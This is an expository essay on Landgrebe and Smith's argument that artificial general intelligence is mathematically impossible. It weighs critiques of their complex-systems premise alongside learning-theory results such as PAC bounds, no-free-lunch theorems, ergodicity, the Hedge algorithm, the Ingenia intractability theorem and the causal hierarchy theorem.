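Two numbers, the angle and the velocity, fully describe the state of a simple pendulum at any moment. A system's phase space is the set of all states it can be in, and the pendulum's phase space stays the same however long it swings. A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, has no stable phase space. They list seven properties of complex systems, which Jonathan Simon summarises in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024).

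| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | The system's boundaries and its kinds of element change | English keeps gaining words and losing others |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of element interact in different ways | In a cell, enzymes called kinases move phosphate from the fuel molecule ATP to proteins, which mass and velocity alone cannot describe |
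| Force overlay | The fundamental forces of physics act together | In a body, gravity pulls on the blood, electromagnetism binds molecules, the strong force binds atomic nuclei, and the weak force makes a few potassium atoms decay |
| Non-ergodicity | The average over one long history differs from the average over all possible histories | A child who grows up in Japan does not end up speaking every language in proportion to its number of speakers |
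| Drivenness | An outside source of energy keeps the system from settling down | Coffee cools to room temperature and stays there, but sunlight keeps the atmosphere moving |
| Context-dependence | The line between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting | A passer-by who joins a conversation becomes part of it |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later | Two double pendulums released from almost the same position soon swing quite differently |

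Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2024 that any one of these properties makes a system complex, and that a logic system has none. Requiring only one makes B3 easy to accept, since the brain surely has at least one, but it makes B2 much harder to defend.

A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, can be simulated even though its long-term motion can't be predicted. It is chaotic, so it counts as a complex system if chaos is the standard. If an error doubled every second, a mistake of a millionth of a degree would grow to about one degree in twenty seconds, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Nobody can say where a particular double pendulum will be after a few minutes. Yet its equations are textbook physics, and a programmer can put them into the same kind of loop that simulates a simple pendulum and get motion like that of a real double pendulum.

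If a system must have all seven properties, B2 becomes more plausible but B3 becomes less certain. Simon questions whether force overlay applies to the brain in any sense that matters. He also points out that researchers disagree about whether a healthy brain is chaotic or only close to chaos.

Rapaport also objects that, at one point in the book, Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. If that is how they define complex systems, B2 is true by definition and B3 assumes what they set out to prove. Defining complex systems by the seven properties instead avoids this circularity, but then someone must show that a system with those properties cannot have an adequate model.

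### What B2 rules out

Simon reports that Landgrebe and Smith call a model synoptic if people can use it to build all or part of a system, or to imitate how it behaves. A model is adequate if it meets its requirements, either because its errors are too small to measure or because they are larger but don't matter for those requirements. A tide table that is ten minutes out is adequate for a swimmer, but perhaps not for a captain who has to cross a sandbar at high water.

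B2 therefore allows for partial models of complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such models exist, and in 2026 they gave large language models as an example, since these capture mostly correct syntax. But they deny that anybody could model the total behaviour of a complex system, including the cognitive abilities of a brain.

In the book, they call something technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if a solution cannot exist "for a priori reasons of mathematics". They mainly intend the mathematical sense of "impossible", and they compare AGI with a perpetual motion machine.

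One of their examples of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. One could then write a program D that reads another program's text, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist, however clever the programmer or powerful the computer.

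Their other example is the n-body problem, finding a formula for the paths of several bodies that attract one another by gravity. For three or more bodies there is no general formula of the usual kind, but engineers don't need one because they can calculate the paths in small steps. Simon points to two NASA missions, OSIRIS-REx, which collected samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away and sent them back to Earth, and DART, which deliberately struck an asteroid 160 metres wide and changed its course. The model is adequate without the exact formula, so a proof that one kind of solution is impossible may have no bearing on whether an adequate model exists.

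### A model nobody has, or a model nobody could have

Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith conflate the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems with the claim that no such method is possible. They support the first claim at length by going through the existing kinds of model and explaining why each falls short. Rapaport says that to establish the second, they would need a proof like the one for the halting problem, which they do not have.

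Landgrebe and Smith anticipated part of this. They agree that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but they think that modelling a mind would take a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They add that eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, concluded that such a discovery would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and says that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. The computer scientist Walid Saba, who reviewed the book in 2022, had the same reservation and wrote that "never" is a very long time, although he thought the book was perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-like AI.

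In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that human mathematics can capture only regularities, and that this restriction almost certainly has a biological basis. That may be true, but in their book they had claimed a mathematical impossibility, a kind that does not depend on any shortcomings of human brains. No mathematician of any species could solve the halting problem, for example. A biological limit on human mathematicians is an empirical matter, and an optimiser that searches through billions of parameters might not share it.

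Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper has the same tension. They repeat in the abstract that AGI is mathematically impossible, but later describe their claim as the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". B2 is therefore better understood as a forecast than as a theorem. They have reasons for it, and past failures to model brains support it, but new results can count against it.

### How good the model has to be

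Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding perfection. They write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI meant to replace people in complex tasks in natural environments. Rapaport replies that people don't make exact predictions either. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine would only have to fall within it.

He adds that a partial model may even be an advantage. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model leaves out most of the world, and that anyone who tried to take in everything would be unable to act. He also borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a balloonist would find a description of every atom of gas in the balloon useless and distracting.

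Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, and they deny that perfection plays any role in their argument. Their example is a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. Nobody can model how the parrot does this, let alone how people think.

Their definition of "adequate" supports the denial, since it allows for harmless errors. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland misses this in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), even though he endorses the argument. He restates it as the claim that nobody can construct "complete mathematical models of complex systems". He rejects only the book's title, because he thinks machines could come to rule the world by making people less capable.

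Giving up the demand for perfection weakens the argument. If an approximation might be enough, the fact that nobody can model the whole brain does not rule out reproducing intelligence, because the missing details may not matter to it. Rapaport asked what turbulence, one of the book's main examples, has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith answered that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence and that its electrical activity has similar patterns. But blood flows smoothly through the brain's smallest vessels. Even where the flow is irregular, an engineer would need to reproduce it only if thought depended on its details, and Landgrebe and Smith do not show that it does.

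Simon raises a related problem about complex systems outside the brain, such as the weather and the stock market. He reads an earlier paper by Landgrebe and Smith as arguing that people cope with these systems, and that a computer could do so only with adequate and synoptic models of them. If coping means doing as well as somebody who had such models, Simon argues, then people do not cope, since they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion and hope for the best. If it means muddling through, a computer could probably do that too, with the same rough rules.

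Landgrebe and Smith agreed that this argument fails, but said that it was not theirs. Their agreement still matters, because if people get by without adequate and synoptic models of their surroundings, a machine that only has to do as well as people does not need such models either. The remaining question is whether it needs a model of the brain itself.

### One hurricane or any hurricane

Landgrebe and Smith also argue against approximate models of the brain. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they write that approximations of a complex system are bound to fail because their results "will deviate exponentially from reality". This fairly describes forecasts of a chaotic system's course, but it may not matter for AGI, because, as Simon points out, predicting a particular hurricane is different from generating a realistic one. A simulated storm can still be realistic after it has diverged from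 the storm it was meant to predict.

Simon applies this to people. Somebody may have to choose between two jobs with little reason to prefer either. A model of that person might choose differently, and the two would then lead different lives. The model would have failed as a copy, but it might be just as intelligent as the original.

Artificial neural networks present the same difficulty as brains. Simon notes that nobody can copy a particular network without its exact parameters, because a slightly stronger connection between two units could alter a few decisions and so change everything that follows. Engineers can still train another network that is just as capable. He also compares AGI with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that hip-hop producers used to make music even though it could not reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing.

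The distinction weakens the argument considerably but, as Simon himself says, does not show that anybody can build an AGI. An intelligent machine might still have to contain something that only an adequate model of a complex system could supply.

Landgrebe and Smith also offer a short proof that this is hopeless. They argue that a program consists of simple computable operations, so any model it contains is a model of a logic system, even if people use it to approximate a complex one. Simon replies that this confuses a model with what it models. A program that simulates the weather is a process in a logic system, but that doesn't stop it from modelling a complex system, just as being flat doesn't stop a map from representing the Alps.

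He gives the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, as an example of complicated behaviour from a simple program. It consists of a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Three live cells in a row flip between horizontal and vertical for ever, but one pattern of only five cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can work out the fate of every starting pattern, so in general the only way to find out what happens is to run the program.

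In his review of the book, Simon goes further and suggests that the Game of Life arguably has all seven properties when viewed from inside the simulation. He says much the same about neural networks during training, when their parameters keep changing and the optimiser can get stuck.

Landgrebe and Smith answered that a logic system can produce output that resembles some of a complex system's output without being a complex system itself. They gave the example of ChatGPT, which is not a complex system although its answers resemble a person's in some ways. They are right that the Game of Life doesn't meet their definition of a complex system, because its grid and rules never change. But their argument is about behaviour, since they define emulation as the imitation of behaviour and count anything that copes as well as people do as an AGI. A program that behaved well enough would therefore be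 an AGI by their definition, whether or not it was a complex system. Resembling a person in some ways is not enough, but people have to test programs to find out how far the resemblance can go.

### Machines that surprise their makers

In *What is a machine?*, from the 2024 symposium, Schulz and Hastings object to a different part of the argument. They agree that digital computers can run only mathematical functions, "whether designed or learned from data", and that such functions cannot fully reproduce human intelligence. But they think Landgrebe and Smith go too far by ruling out all intelligent machines. As Schulz and Hastings read the argument, something counts as a machine only if its makers know and intend its outputs and have a model that predicts what it will do in any situation. Something intelligent would be unpredictable almost by definition, so it could not be a machine in this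 sense, but somebody might still create it.

Schulz and Hastings imagine an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings who engineer simple bacteria. Some of the bacteria drift to Earth frozen in rock or ice, and over billions of years they evolve into people. Humans would then be intelligent descendants of machines. Schulz and Hastings consider the story very improbable, but they say that its being possible is enough to refute a claim of "never".

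Landgrebe and Smith replied that this definition of a machine does not appear in their book. They define a machine as a logic system that people plan to produce an intended behaviour, which does not always occur. They also insist that machines cannot evolve as organisms do, because engineers design them with a fixed phase space. This is a reasonable answer to the story about bacteria, which does not help anyone build an AGI on a computer. However, a system with a fixed phase space can still produce surprising results. Thompson's circuit evolved within a fixed set of 1,800-bit strings, and he could not fully explain the result.

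Landgrebe and Smith then stated the general principle that engineers can build something to given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts it will meet them. This is the third reading of the modelling premise. But in the same reply they conceded that a machine needs only some scheme of testing, not necessarily a mathematical one. As an example, they said there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow a car or an aircraft by friction.

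Engineers do have equations for how tyres behave. The best known, the "magic formula" of the Dutch engineer Hans Pacejka, is not derived from the physics of rubber. Engineers choose its coefficients to fit measurements of real tyres, much as an optimiser chooses the parameters of a spam filter. With or without such a formula, they trust a tyre because they have tested it, so the example counts against the principle it was supposed to qualify.

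Landgrebe and Smith weaken the principle again when they discuss AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. They compare designing such networks to alchemy, because engineers try different arrangements until one works. Engineers who work this way have no model for predicting which network will meet the requirements.

Another of Saba's examples of something people can build but not predict is a program in the programming language LISP that rewrites itself while it runs. Because of the halting problem, no general method can predict what such programs will do, but ordinary computers run them without difficulty. This refutes the idea that people can run only what they can predict, but not the second reading of the premise, since the program's text and input together determine everything it does.

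*Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous finalist in a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws a more worrying conclusion. People often build things they do not understand, the reviewer writes, so the complexity of intelligent systems may not prevent anyone from building them, but it may prevent anyone from formally guaranteeing that they are safe.

### Whether physics makes the brain computable

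The same reviewer raised an objection from physics that Landgrebe and Smith have since answered at length. It starts from Deutsch's principle of universality, which physicists now call the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The original Church-Turing thesis concerns only what a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985, Deutsch extended it to physical objects. Because an ordinary Turing machine cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, he described a universal quantum computer that could.

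Landgrebe and Smith reconstruct the objection as follows. The brain is a finite physical system. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system's state at time t is its initial state multiplied by U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, represents the energies of the system's parts and their interactions. A universal quantum computer can calculate this to any desired precision, so it can simulate a brain, and AGI is therefore possible in principle.

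They answer, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture. The second edition of their book (2025) has a new chapter on the status of physics, which they say shows that physics provides only very incomplete models of nature, mostly suited to artificial or highly idealised settings.

More importantly, they answer that the calculation cannot start without H and the initial state. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Even if each particle had only two possible states, a quantum computer would need 10²⁶ quantum bits to hold the brain's state, and an ordinary computer would generally need 2 to the power of 10²⁶ numbers. Nobody could measure all this in a living brain.

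This is a convincing reply to anyone who treats the principle as a construction plan. It also clarifies their position, which is that nobody can obtain the right program, not that the brain does something no computer could do. They write that they do not claim the dynamics of a complex system are "uncomputable once known". But the particle count matters only to people who want to copy a brain atom by atom. Wilczek's balloonist can ignore the atoms, and nobody yet knows how much of the brain's detail an intelligent system could ignore.

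Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not help, because it would reproduce only one possible history and would not predict an open environment. This argument fails because, by their own account, the human brain responds adequately to unpredictable situations without any preparation, which is what they call intelligence. An exact simulation of the brain, placed in similar surroundings, would respond in the same way, even though, like the brain, it would have no model that predicts its environment.

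### Which models count

The argument from complex systems has two premises. The first is that a computer can reproduce a phenomenon only if it has been mathematically modelled, and the second is that complex systems cannot be modelled this way. The argument is valid only if "mathematical model" means the same thing in both. If it means an explicit model, the first premise conflicts with the evidence, because trained programs reproduce some behaviour for which nobody had written equations. If it also includes learned models, that evidence no longer counts against the first premise, but the second must then claim that no optimiser could ever find a model of a complex system.

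Some of the evidence in the book supports only the narrower version of B2. For example, Landgrebe and Smith mention that the standard 1,696-page neuroscience textbook contains almost no mathematics. This is good evidence that neuroscientists lack equations for the brain, but a shortage of equations in textbooks did not stop developers from training spam filters. The lack of exact solutions to the equations of many complex systems is also a fact about explicit mathematics. Anyone who used such evidence for B2 while defending B1 with the wider meaning would be switching between two meanings.

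Landgrebe and Smith avoid this mistake, at least when they state their position carefully. They accept that learned models are mathematical models, and in their 2026 paper they rule out adequate models of complex systems, whether people write them or optimisers find them. They therefore use the wider meaning in both premises, which keeps the argument valid but leaves them a great deal to prove in B2.

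Landgrebe and Smith's main reason for the wider B2 is that non-ergodic processes provide no fixed distribution from which to draw training data. They also appeal to the second edition's discussion of practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how behind much of what people do, and say that nobody could ever supply training data for it. Both claims are about what data can teach a machine, and the steps from A1 to C establish neither. Near the end of the 2026 paper, they express confidence that learning systems cannot acquire models that stay reliable while the world keeps changing.

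## What mathematics proves about learning without a description of the target

What a machine can learn from data is partly a mathematical question. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will do well without any description of the target, and others set limits that no learner can exceed. All these theorems depend on assumptions, and most of the dispute is about whether human behaviour satisfies them.

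### What a network can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved the first universal approximation theorems. They concern networks with one layer of units between input and output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies a fixed function σ to the total. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' results. In the version that Landgrebe and Smith quote, σ can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance above zero, some such network stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region.

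If σ turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, each unit adds one bend to a graph made of straight lines. For the function x² between 0 and 1, ten units can join the points of the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The largest gap between the lines and the curve is 0.0025. With a hundred units, it is 0.000025.

Landgrebe and Smith point out three limits of the universal approximation theorem. It shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on finite data will find it. It covers a fixed function on a compact region, whereas complex systems have open and shifting regions. It also applies only if there is a stable function to approximate.

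They are right about the first two. The ten-unit network shows the second, because it continues in a straight line beyond 1 and gives 2.9 for an input of 2, where the correct answer is 4. The third is only partly right, because whether a function is stable depends on its input. There is no stable reply to the word "yes", but there may be one to the whole conversation leading up to it. When more than one reply would do, a network can assign probabilities to several. The difficulty remains when the right reply depends on something missing from the input, such as this morning's news.

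Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the capacity to represent a function is not the limiting factor. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy agrees. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he sorted well-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they assert, and found that a surprising number amount to the claim that a model cannot learn something from a feasible amount of data.

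### How many examples are enough

Leslie Valiant founded the mathematical study of this question with *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming, and he asked which tasks a machine could learn this way in reasonable time. He required only that the learner be probably approximately correct, meaning that it had a high probability of finding a rule with few errors.

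The simplest result of this kind takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a developer lists a finite set H of candidate rules before seeing any data, and then collects n examples, each drawn independently from the same distribution. A rule's error rate on the examples will usually be close to its true error rate. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, the probability that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the |H| rules is at most |H| times as large. Setting 2|H|e^(−2nε²) equal to a small number δ and solving for n gives

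n = ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

With a million candidate rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, n is about 3,823. After that many examples, the developer can be 99 per cent confident that every rule's measured error is within five percentage points of its true error. If the best rule got 8 per cent of the examples wrong, the developer can expect it to get at most 13 per cent of future cases wrong. A billion candidate rules would require only about 1,400 more examples, because n grows with the logarithm of |H|.

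The formula contains nothing about the target. The rules could be about spam, tumours or chess, and the developer needs no equation for any of them. This is a mathematical counterpart to the spam filter example, and it counts against the first reading of the modelling premise.

The number of possible inputs does not appear in this bound either, so variety alone does not increase the number of examples it gives, just as a pollster does not need a larger sample for a larger country. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody could ever collect enough data to train a machine for conversation, because human dialogue varies inexhaustibly. The bound does depend on how many rules the learner has to choose between, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every set containing a good rule for conversation is too large.

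The guarantee covers only how accurately the developer can measure error, so all million rules might still be bad. It is also practically useless for large networks. The original Transformer's 213 million parameters, at 32 bits each, allow 2 to the power of 6.8 billion settings. Treating each setting as a candidate rule gives a bound of about 945 billion examples. The developers had at most 36 million pairs of sentences, yet the program translated well, so something other than a small number of candidates must explain its success.

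Testing a finished network takes far fewer examples, because there is only one rule to check. With |H| = 1, the formula gives 1,060 fresh examples for the same accuracy and confidence, however large the network is. The developers of the spam filter could therefore estimate its error rate without a theory of spam, at least until spammers changed their wording. But they could not tell from an average error rate which cases would go wrong.

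### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The "no free lunch" theorems, whose best-known form for machine learning David Wolpert published in 1996, show why examples alone are never enough. Suppose a filter looks at three yes-or-no features of an email: whether it contains "winner", whether it has a link and whether the recipient knows the sender. There are eight kinds of email, and the developer has seen the correct labels for six. The other two can be labelled in four ways, all of which fit the data. If all four are equally likely, every learning method will on average label one of the two correctly, which is no better than tossing a coin.

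A learner can do better than a coin flip only if some ways of extending the data are more likely than others and the learner favours the likely ones. Researchers call this preference the learner's inductive bias. The Dreyfus brothers described the same problem when they said that a network can generalise from its examples in countless ways.

A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shows how much depends on the match between the bias and the data. They trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with randomly chosen labels. The networks learned the training labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs. When trained on the true labels, the same kinds of network also did well on new photographs. They could have memorised either set of labels, so the difference came from the regularities in real images and labels.

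The assumption can be far weaker than a description of the target. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose bias suits natural images. These networks detect the same small patterns at every position in a picture. The designer assumes that an edge looks much the same on the left as on the right, but doesn't have to know what a cat looks like.

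If a defender of the modelling premise counts this assumption as a model, then the premise requires only a general hint about the target, and the lack of equations for the mind is no longer an obstacle. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good bias for training an AGI, but as far as he knows, nobody has proved that finding one is mathematically impossible.

### The argument from ergodicity

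Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that if the process behind the data is non-ergodic, the data a system receives in use will follow a different distribution from its training data, and that a low training error will not guarantee good performance under this distribution shift. They hold that human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, and conclude that it is impossible to sample adequately from the distribution that human intelligence generates.

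A gamble from Peters's *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019) illustrates non-ergodicity. A player starts with one dollar and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth across all possible players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 0.9. The typical player's wealth is therefore multiplied by about √0.9 ≈ 0.949 each round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

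After a hundred rounds, average wealth is about $131, but a player with fifty heads and fifty tails has half a cent. Only about one player in seven comes out ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for the high average. Wealth is non-ergodic because the average over players differs from what happens to one player over time.

A machine can nevertheless learn this game easily. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) analyses the same coin toss and points out that the growth factors are independent and that their distribution never changes. The logarithm of the growth factor is ergodic, with an average of about −0.053 per round. A machine that observes one player for 1,060 rounds can estimate the probability of heads to within five percentage points, with 99 per cent confidence. Players need heads about 55.7 per cent of the time to break even, so the machine could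 tell even from an estimate of 55 per cent that a typical player loses. It can then simulate the game for any number of rounds and calculate the range of likely outcomes.

Landgrebe and Smith seem to foresee this. They say that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems" and that people cannot treat non-ergodic phenomena as regular, that is, as containing recurrent patterns. But if the gamble is both non-ergodic and learnable, non-ergodicity alone does not make something unlearnable. Their argument then depends on the claim that complex systems lack the recurrent patterns a learner needs, which the ergodic theorem does not establish.

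Non-ergodicity also does not imply a changing distribution. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, then tosses it for ever. The process is non-ergodic because the average over all possible histories is 50 per cent heads, while the share of heads in any single history settles at 90 or 10 per cent. Yet after twenty tosses a learner will almost certainly know which coin it is, and all later tosses will follow the same distribution. Conversely, if the person swapped the coins at random about once in a million tosses, the process would be ergodic, but the first thousand tosses could still be a very poor guide to what happened after a swap.

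Their everyday example raises another difficulty. They say that the particles in an undisturbed bottle of water behave ergodically but stop doing so when someone heats the bottle. Yet we can calculate that a two-kilowatt kettle needs just under three minutes to boil a litre of water from 20 °C, ignoring the heat that escapes. This calculation doesn't require the paths of the particles. Non-ergodic behaviour in one quantity therefore doesn't settle whether the quantity of interest is predictable.

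Landgrebe and Smith are right that a changing distribution removes the usual guarantee of success, but a learner without that guarantee may still succeed. A filter may catch or miss a new kind of spam, and the theorem about fixed distributions doesn't determine which. To prove that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would need a theorem that every learner fails on the kind of change people cope with.

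### Guarantees in a changing world

Some guarantees don't require a fixed distribution. In 1997 Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published Hedge, an algorithm for a learner who must choose among several experts, which may be people, programs or rules of thumb. In each round the learner follows one expert's advice and then finds out how badly each expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Every expert starts with a weight of 1. After each round, Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and the learner picks the next expert at random with probability proportional to its weight. For 10,000 rounds and 100 experts, the best η is about 0.061, so an expert that is completely wrong in a round loses about 6 per cent of its weight.

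With N experts and T rounds, the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The first term is large if the learner adjusts too slowly, and the second if it overreacts. The best choice of η makes them equal, and their sum is then

√((T/2) ln N).

For 10,000 rounds and 100 experts, each term is about 76 and the total is about 152. If the best expert makes 1,000 mistakes, the learner can expect to make at most about 1,152. This bound holds for any sequence of events, even one that an opponent has chosen in advance to cause mistakes, so the events need not come from a probability distribution.

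The guarantee compares the learner only with the best expert, so if all hundred experts do badly, the learner will too. The learner must also find out after each round how every expert would have done. This is rarely possible in a conversation, because nobody sees how the other replies would have gone.

A single rule may also be a poor standard in a changing world, but an expert can be a schedule of rules, such as following the first rule until round 3,000 and the second after that. There are about e^127.5 schedules that switch ten times among a hundred rules over 10,000 rounds. With this many experts, the same formula gives a bound of about 799 extra mistakes, or 8 per cent of rounds. The learner can therefore cope with occasional changes, but frequent changes make the bound too weak to be useful.

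*Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series* (2015), by Vitaly Kuznetsov and Mehryar Mohri, deals with series whose distribution may change over time. Its bound on a forecasting rule's expected error in the next period has three main parts: a weighted average of the rule's past errors, a term for the size of the set of rules it was chosen from, and a quantity called the discrepancy. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all the rules in the set, between a rule's expected error in the next period and the weighted average of its expected errors in the past. If a rule's past errors average 4 per cent, the discrepancy is 3 percentage points and the remaining terms add 2, its expected error in the next period should be at most 9 per cent.

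Kuznetsov and Mohri showed that a forecaster can estimate the discrepancy from data if the most recent stretch of the series is close enough to what comes next. The forecaster can then give more weight to the parts of the past that resemble the present. If the future is unlike any part of the past, the discrepancy is large and the bound is useless.

These results replace a yes-or-no assumption with a matter of degree. Landgrebe and Smith's wider version of B2, that no optimiser can find an adequate model of a complex system, would follow if the discrepancy were large for every useful set of rules. That condition can be tested empirically, for example by measuring how far ahead trained networks can forecast chaotic systems.

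### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try more directly to prove that learning cannot produce human-like intelligence, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists. But they argue that nobody can find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. If they are right, Landgrebe and Smith have the support they need for their claim that no optimiser will ever find an adequate model of the mind.

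The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited size whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than random behaviour would be. She does not have to succeed every time, and the margin over random behaviour may shrink as situations become more complex. For a situation that takes n bits to describe, a margin of 1/n² is enough. For 100 bits, that is a hundredth of a percentage point.

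The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

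Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Somebody could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, then run it many times and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect program existed, at least one run would very probably produce a program that did better than chance, and if none existed, no run could. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

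Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "at best decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They say the same about systems for single abilities such as language or reasoning.

Guerzhoy replies that the proof switches to a different problem partway through. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones nobody has found in human behaviour, such as the outputs of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable. The theorem rules out a method that works on every efficiently sampled distribution, but a method that fails on the cryptographic ones might still learn from human examples.

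Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also rule out tasks that machines can learn. Replacing "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged, yet networks have learned to label those photographs. The reasoning would also prove that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

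The theorem's standard for success is also so low that a program can meet it without learning anything. Suppose the situations are typed conversations and the behaviours are replies. Nearly all random strings of characters are gibberish, but a person might answer "I don't know" in a fair number of conversations. A program that always gives this answer therefore does much better than chance, as the theorem defines it. Van Rooij and colleagues cannot be right that practical AI systems fail to meet this standard. They could set a higher one, but then they would need a proof about human behaviour in particular.

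Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. He says that repairing the theorem would require defining "human-like" precisely and showing that the actual distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn, even for a method with a suitable bias. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest repeated in 2026 that AI systems are decoys, citing their earlier paper.

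In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a good reason to doubt that every way of producing intelligence is intractable. It is a weaker defence of learning from recorded behaviour, because evolution tested organisms in the world over billions of years rather than learning from recordings.

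### What observation leaves undecided

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, has a different objection to learning from data alone. He distinguishes three kinds of question: what we can expect when we see something, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. He argues that intelligence requires answers to all three and that, without causal assumptions, we can answer only the first from passively observed data.

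Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard formalized this as the causal hierarchy theorem, published in 2022. It covers systems in which each variable depends on other variables and on chance. For almost all of these systems, in a precise mathematical sense, the answers to one kind of question do not determine the answers to the next kind.

Two lights on a control panel show why. Each light is on half the time, and the two match 80 per cent of the time. In panel A, a random signal sets the left light, and the right light copies the left with 80 per cent reliability. In panel B, the signal sets the right light, and the left light copies the right with the same reliability.

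| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Both lights on | 40% | 40% |
| Both lights off | 40% | 40% |
| Only the left light on | 10% | 10% |
| Only the right light on | 10% | 10% |
| Right light on after someone switches on the left | 80% | 50% |

The first four rows are identical, so a learner who only watches cannot tell the panels apart, even with a trillion observations and a perfect network. The bound from learning theory guarantees good predictions only for cases that arise in the same way as the examples, so it doesn't cover cases where someone switches on a light by hand.

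This limit applies equally to a human scientist who only watches, but not to a learner that can act. If the learner switches on the left light a hundred times and guesses panel A when the right light comes on more than 65 times, its chance of being wrong is at most about 1 per cent, by Hoeffding's inequality. A program that plays games, controls a robot or runs its own code can make such interventions. It doesn't need anyone to write down the causal structure beforehand, although other theorems suggest that an agent that copes well with enough interventions must have acquired a causal model of some kind.

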